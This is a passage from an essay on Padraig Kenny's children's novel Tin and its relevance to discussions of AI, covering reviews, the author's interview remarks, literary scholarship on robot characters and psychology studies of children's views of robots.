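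Even so, School Library Journal's view is more convincing. A children's novel can raise a hard question without having its characters discuss it, as this one does when a man on the doorstep kicks a machine that has just called his wife "Mummy". Readers who want the characters to work through the problem may well be disappointed, but a teacher might prefer to leave that discussion to the class.

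## The book in discussion of AI and of children's ideas about it

Kenny published *Tin* almost five years before ChatGPT brought AI into homes and schools. Several reviewers mentioned AI anyway, mostly in a sentence or two, but nobody appears to have written about the novel and AI at length since.

### Reviewers and booksellers

In June 2018 the library blogger behind Momo Time to Read noted how often AI was in the news, linked to the debate, and suggested that *Tin* imagines how today's machines might have begun. This isn't literally true, since nothing in the history of computing resembles a glyph. The blogger also found a hope for kindness in the book, which is a better reason to bring it into the debate.

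That August, Library Girl asked whether people are right to want robotic companions, and whether such robots will one day think for themselves and escape human control. In *Tin*, the mechanical children already think for themselves. Jack and the others use their freedom to rescue a friend, while the dangerous character is Blake, a human. Library Girl also saw the danger in people, writing that the book shows what could happen if the technology fell into the wrong hands.

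The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer called the novel's metaphysical questions "especially prescient" for children growing up amid talk about the ethics of AI, but did not say which questions. BooksForTopics posed specific questions about rights for mechanical beings, robots that can harm people and a common ethics for engineers. The question of whether robots should be "programmed" to be able to hurt others fits the book least well, because Kenny's engineers animate mechanicals rather than program them.

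Jones ended her review by recommending C. Robert Cargill's *Sea of Rust*, about a robot trying to survive in a hostile world, to readers who wanted "a much more adult" treatment of AI. She evidently saw *Tin* as a children's book about AI. The Irish bookseller Dubray Books lists *Tin* under "Artificial Intelligence", but also under "Electronics Engineering", so its categories are not a reliable guide to a book's content.

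*Tin* is not on School Reading List's *Books about AI and AI ethics for children and teens*, which the teacher Tom Tolkien last updated in June 2026. The list has 22 titles for ages 7 to 12, including *The Wild Robot* and Kenny's later novel *After* (2025). Tolkien probably wanted one book by Kenny and chose the newer one, which has an AI in it. *Tin*'s age and lack of computers are less likely reasons, because he includes Ted Hughes's *The Iron Man*, a 1968 story about a metal giant of unknown origin.

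### How far the comparison goes

The comparison with AI works best for the people who make the machines. The Laws of Mechanics put duties on engineers, and real AI laws likewise have to bind developers, because fining a program would achieve nothing. The novel's licence also resembles a real proposal. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems.

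Kenny's story gives some reasons to doubt that a licence is enough. Absalom works without one. Cormier presumably had every licence available, and he still built Christopher. A licensing system can keep incompetent people out of a trade if it catches them, but it does less to stop a brilliant person who has decided to break the rules.

Absalom's visit to the Chapmans also has a close modern equivalent in Sophie Cameron's *Our Sister Again*, which is on Tolkien's list for teenagers. In that novel, an AI company offers to recreate a dead girl from her internet history, and her grieving family accepts. Absalom also offers a replacement for a dead child, but he knows nothing about the boy and doesn't try to copy him. He relies instead on a wig and some talk of Father Christmas.

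The comparison between mechanicals and AI starts to fail over how each works. A mechanical runs on magic, whereas a chatbot's behaviour, including faults that nobody intended, comes from training on enormous quantities of text. A child who knows only *Tin* would not know why an AI might be biased, make up facts or repeat someone's private information. Mechanicals do learn, as Jack did when Absalom taught him to tilt his head at customers, but they learn as a boy would. The introduction to School Reading List's page lists truth, privacy, bias, kindness and human judgement as the things that still matter, and *Tin* is useful mainly for the last two.

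Each mechanical also has only one body. A company can run thousands of copies of the same AI model and restore it from a backup, so it is hard to say what would count as an AI's death. When a mechanical dies in *Tin*, the friends lose him or her for good, and much of the sadness in the last part of the book depends on this.

*Tin* skips the question people argue about most, which is whether a made being can feel anything. Its law says that engineers confer "life and sentience", and nobody seems to dispute that they can. For real AI, the question is still open. The novel can therefore help a class discuss what people would owe to a machine that can feel, but not how to find out whether a particular machine does. A children's novel about the AI of 2018 would look very dated by now, and *Tin* avoids this by using magic.

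### Kenny's own views

Kenny gave his opinion of AI in an interview about his novel *After*, ReadingZone's *Padraig Kenny* (2025). In *After*, a girl called Jen wanders through a nearly empty world with her android father, and they run into trouble when they meet a community of human survivors. Kenny said he had always wanted to write a science-fiction story and that *After* gave him the opportunity, so he apparently doesn't consider *Tin* science fiction, although several reviewers did.

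He grew up watching *Star Trek* and was drawn to Spock, who is half alien, and Data, an android, because they did not quite fit in with the people around them. He said outsiders interest him most in any story because a writer can use them to "explore what's wrong with structures in society". Christopher is an outsider of this kind, because his society has a law against him.

When the interviewer asked about AI, Kenny picked out the word "pride". In *After*, the world ends because of one man's pride, and perhaps also because of the whole human race's pride in its technology. Kenny added, "Just because something makes things easier doesn't necessarily mean it's good." He believes technology is not bad in itself and that the intention of the people behind it is what really matters.

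Kenny was talking about *After*, seven years after his first novel, but his remark about intention can also be applied to *Tin*. It explains Blake well enough, since he would take a child apart for a trade secret. It explains Cormier less well, because his wish for a child in his family wasn't wicked, yet it still turned out badly for the boy. Pride explains both men better, because a proud engineer can do great harm while meaning well. An AI developer with good intentions can likewise release a system that behaves in ways nobody planned.

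*After* also reverses the family in *Tin*. Cormier, a human, builds a mechanical boy, while in *After* a machine, Father, raises a human girl, Jen, with the help of a parenting book he carries. Kenny thinks Father is probably more of a child than Jen is. In both books somebody has kept the truth from a child. Father hides things from Jen, and Kenny said that a main theme of the novel is the "convenient lies" parents tell to protect their children. In *Stitch* (2024), which came out between the two, a professor creates a boy, so Kenny has now written at least three novels about made people.

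Critics and children have connected *After* with AI much more readily than they did *Tin*. O'Connell opened *Children's books review*, in the *Irish Examiner*, by asking what defines us as human beings in an age of artificial intelligence. The book was on the 9-to-12 shortlist of the 2026 Coventry Inspiration Book Awards, whose *Hooked on Books* page has twelve readers' comments about it. Half of them mention robots or AI, and one just says "AI DAD". In another, a reader called Philip points out that Father is kind and that the machine is the one in danger, which "flips the evil-AI trend on its head", a description that would also fit *Tin*.

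### The "Pinocchio paradigm"

Literary scholars have begun to study robots in children's books, and one of their main complaints is that these robots always want to be human. Hamilton and Piper (2025), in *The Evolution of AI Characters in Children's Literature*, call this the "Pinocchio paradigm", in which an artificial being strives to become human or to win human approval. In their reading of Collodi, the puppet is punished whenever he tries to live on his own terms, and gets his happy ending only when he is indistinguishable from any other boy.

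Their article in *Leaf Journal* discusses three novels that move away from this pattern without quite escaping it. In Mary Pearson's *The Adoration of Jenna Fox* (2008), doctors rebuild a girl around the surviving tenth of her brain after an accident. In *The Wild Robot*, a service robot called Roz makes a life among the animals on an island. Kirsty Applebaum's *TrooFriend* (2020) is about Ivy, an android that parents buy as a friend for their daughter. Hamilton and Piper conclude that all three characters still have to measure up to human standards. They do not mention *Tin*.

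*Tin* partly fits the paradigm. The publisher's line about mechanicals who "want nothing more than to feel human" closely matches the article's account. But the friends set out to get Christopher back, not to become human, and whatever they want for themselves has to wait. Christopher doesn't fit well either, because he never strives to be human.

Of the three, Jenna is the most like Christopher. In the passage that Hamilton and Piper quote, she demands to know where in all his technology her father put her soul. Nobody doubts that Christopher has a soul, but the law forbids him to have one.

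*Tin* does better on another of Hamilton and Piper's complaints, that artificial characters are nearly always alone. When other robots turn up in *The Wild Robot*, they are aggressive and soon destroyed, and Ivy doesn't meet another android until the final pages of *TrooFriend*. Hamilton and Piper therefore suggest a version of the Bechdel test, which a film passes if two women in it talk to each other about something other than a man. A book passes their version if two AI characters talk to each other about something other than humanity, and they think few children's books would pass.

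*Tin* almost certainly passes the test, if mechanicals count as AI. Four of them travel across England with a single human girl, and there is a town of mechanicals for them to find. Their main subject is Christopher, who they know by then is a machine, though a strict examiner might object that they long took him for a human. They must sometimes talk about repairs too, since one boy in the party has a head that keeps coming loose.

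This also shows a weakness in the test. A book can pass and remain inside the paradigm, because its characters could discuss rivets throughout and still want above all to feel human. *Tin* is more vulnerable to Hamilton and Piper's last objection, which is that authors bring a robot to the edge of freedom and then end the book without showing what it does next. According to School Library Journal, Kenny's story ends at about the point where the characters find a home.

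Other scholars have asked similar questions about other books. *The Subjectivity of Robots and the Critique of Anthropocentrism* (2025) examines *Robonlar*, a children's novel in which humans push robots to the margins of society and the robots support one another against them. Life in Absalom's yard is similar. In *D032 N07 C0MpU73*, Varga and Adams (2022) read three picture books about robots, including *Rusty the Squeaky Robot*, and argue that such stories let children think about how people ought to treat machines. They based this argument on their reading of the books and did not test it with children.

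### Use with children

No published study appears to have used *Tin* with children, and no published lesson plan appears to use it to teach about AI. In schools, a writing club studied the novel in 2018 and someone read it aloud to a Year 6 class. The club members' reviews are about suspense and changes of viewpoint, and there is no record of them debating whether Jack has a soul.

The American service TeachingBooks lists the novel for grades 5 to 8 and offers a story map and worksheets on vocabulary, comprehension and cultural representation, most of which would suit any novel. An international school in Singapore has a short review on its library page for *Tin* by Priyanka, who may be a pupil. Priyanka gives a sensible one-sentence answer to the book's main question, that a robot child and a normal child differ in "emotions and expectations" but are the same in friendship and wanting to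 belong.

### What children think about robots

Psychologists have asked children about robots. None of the studies described here used *Tin*, so they can suggest what young readers might already think about robots, but not how the novel affects their thinking.

*The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reports three studies with 287 children aged 6 to 9. The children saw humanoid robots that looked identical but came with different descriptions. One was described as able to think and perceive, another as having feelings and social abilities, a third as having bodily capacities, and a fourth as having none of these. The children then judged how kind, clever, likeable and worth listening to each robot was.

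Because the robots looked the same, any difference in the answers had to come from what the children had heard about the robots' minds. These differences appeared between the ages of 7 and 8 and were stronger in older children. The children trusted a thinking robot over a feeling one on factual matters, but not on social matters. Most readers of *Tin* are 8 or older, so they can probably follow Kenny when he asks them to care about the difference between two mechanical boys who look equally human. The study does not show whether children would think a robot had feelings if no adult had told them so.

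An older experiment, which Varga and Adams cite, comes closer to that question and to the situation in Absalom's yard. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Then an experimenter interrupted a game and put Robovie in a cupboard, while the robot objected that this was unfair. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings and could be their friend. They thought it deserved fair treatment, but they generally also thought it was all right to buy and sell it.

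This is nearly the position of the law-abiding public in *Tin*. A child who shared both opinions from the Robovie interviews, that a robot can have feelings and that it can be sold, might find the first chapter uncomfortable, since Absalom is selling a boy who has feelings. That would be a good place for a teacher to stop and ask questions.

Younger children may put humans first only in some cases. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives*, a 2026 study, preschoolers judged decisions about humans and robots that had earlier behaved well or badly. They rated humans and robots about the same when the decision concerned an ordinary social rule. When it concerned whom to save, they thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot, but their ratings did not differ if both had behaved well. The researchers warn that the contrast between rules and rescues is only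 suggestive, because a direct statistical comparison of the two was not significant. They also did not ask the children whether robots can suffer. If preschoolers do give a well-behaved robot as strong a claim to rescue as a well-behaved human, they would easily accept Jack as a hero.

Chatbots seem to confuse children more. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that children waver between treating an AI as a peer who deserves respect and as an object they can manipulate. When a chatbot fails, some explain the failure by attributing human feelings or character flaws to it. The youngest children did not take in disclaimers about what an AI can and cannot do, though some older children did.

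None of this shows whether a story can change how a child thinks about machines. The nearest evidence comes from drama. *A child-robot theater afterschool program can promote children's conceptualization of social robots* (2025) reports that making theatre with robots can develop children's ideas of what robots' minds can do. Those children worked with real robots, so a novel might have a different effect or none.

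A simple study could test whether reading *Tin* changes children's views of AI. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) used a 25-item interview about whether an artificial agent can, for example, be happy, want things, pretend or understand. That version suits children of about 4 to 6, so readers of *Tin* would need a harder one. A researcher could interview two classes of ten-year-olds, have one class read *Tin* and the other a novel without robots, and then interview both classes again. The questions would have to be about a chatbot as well as Jack to show whether the book had affected the children's views of real AI and not only of mechanicals.
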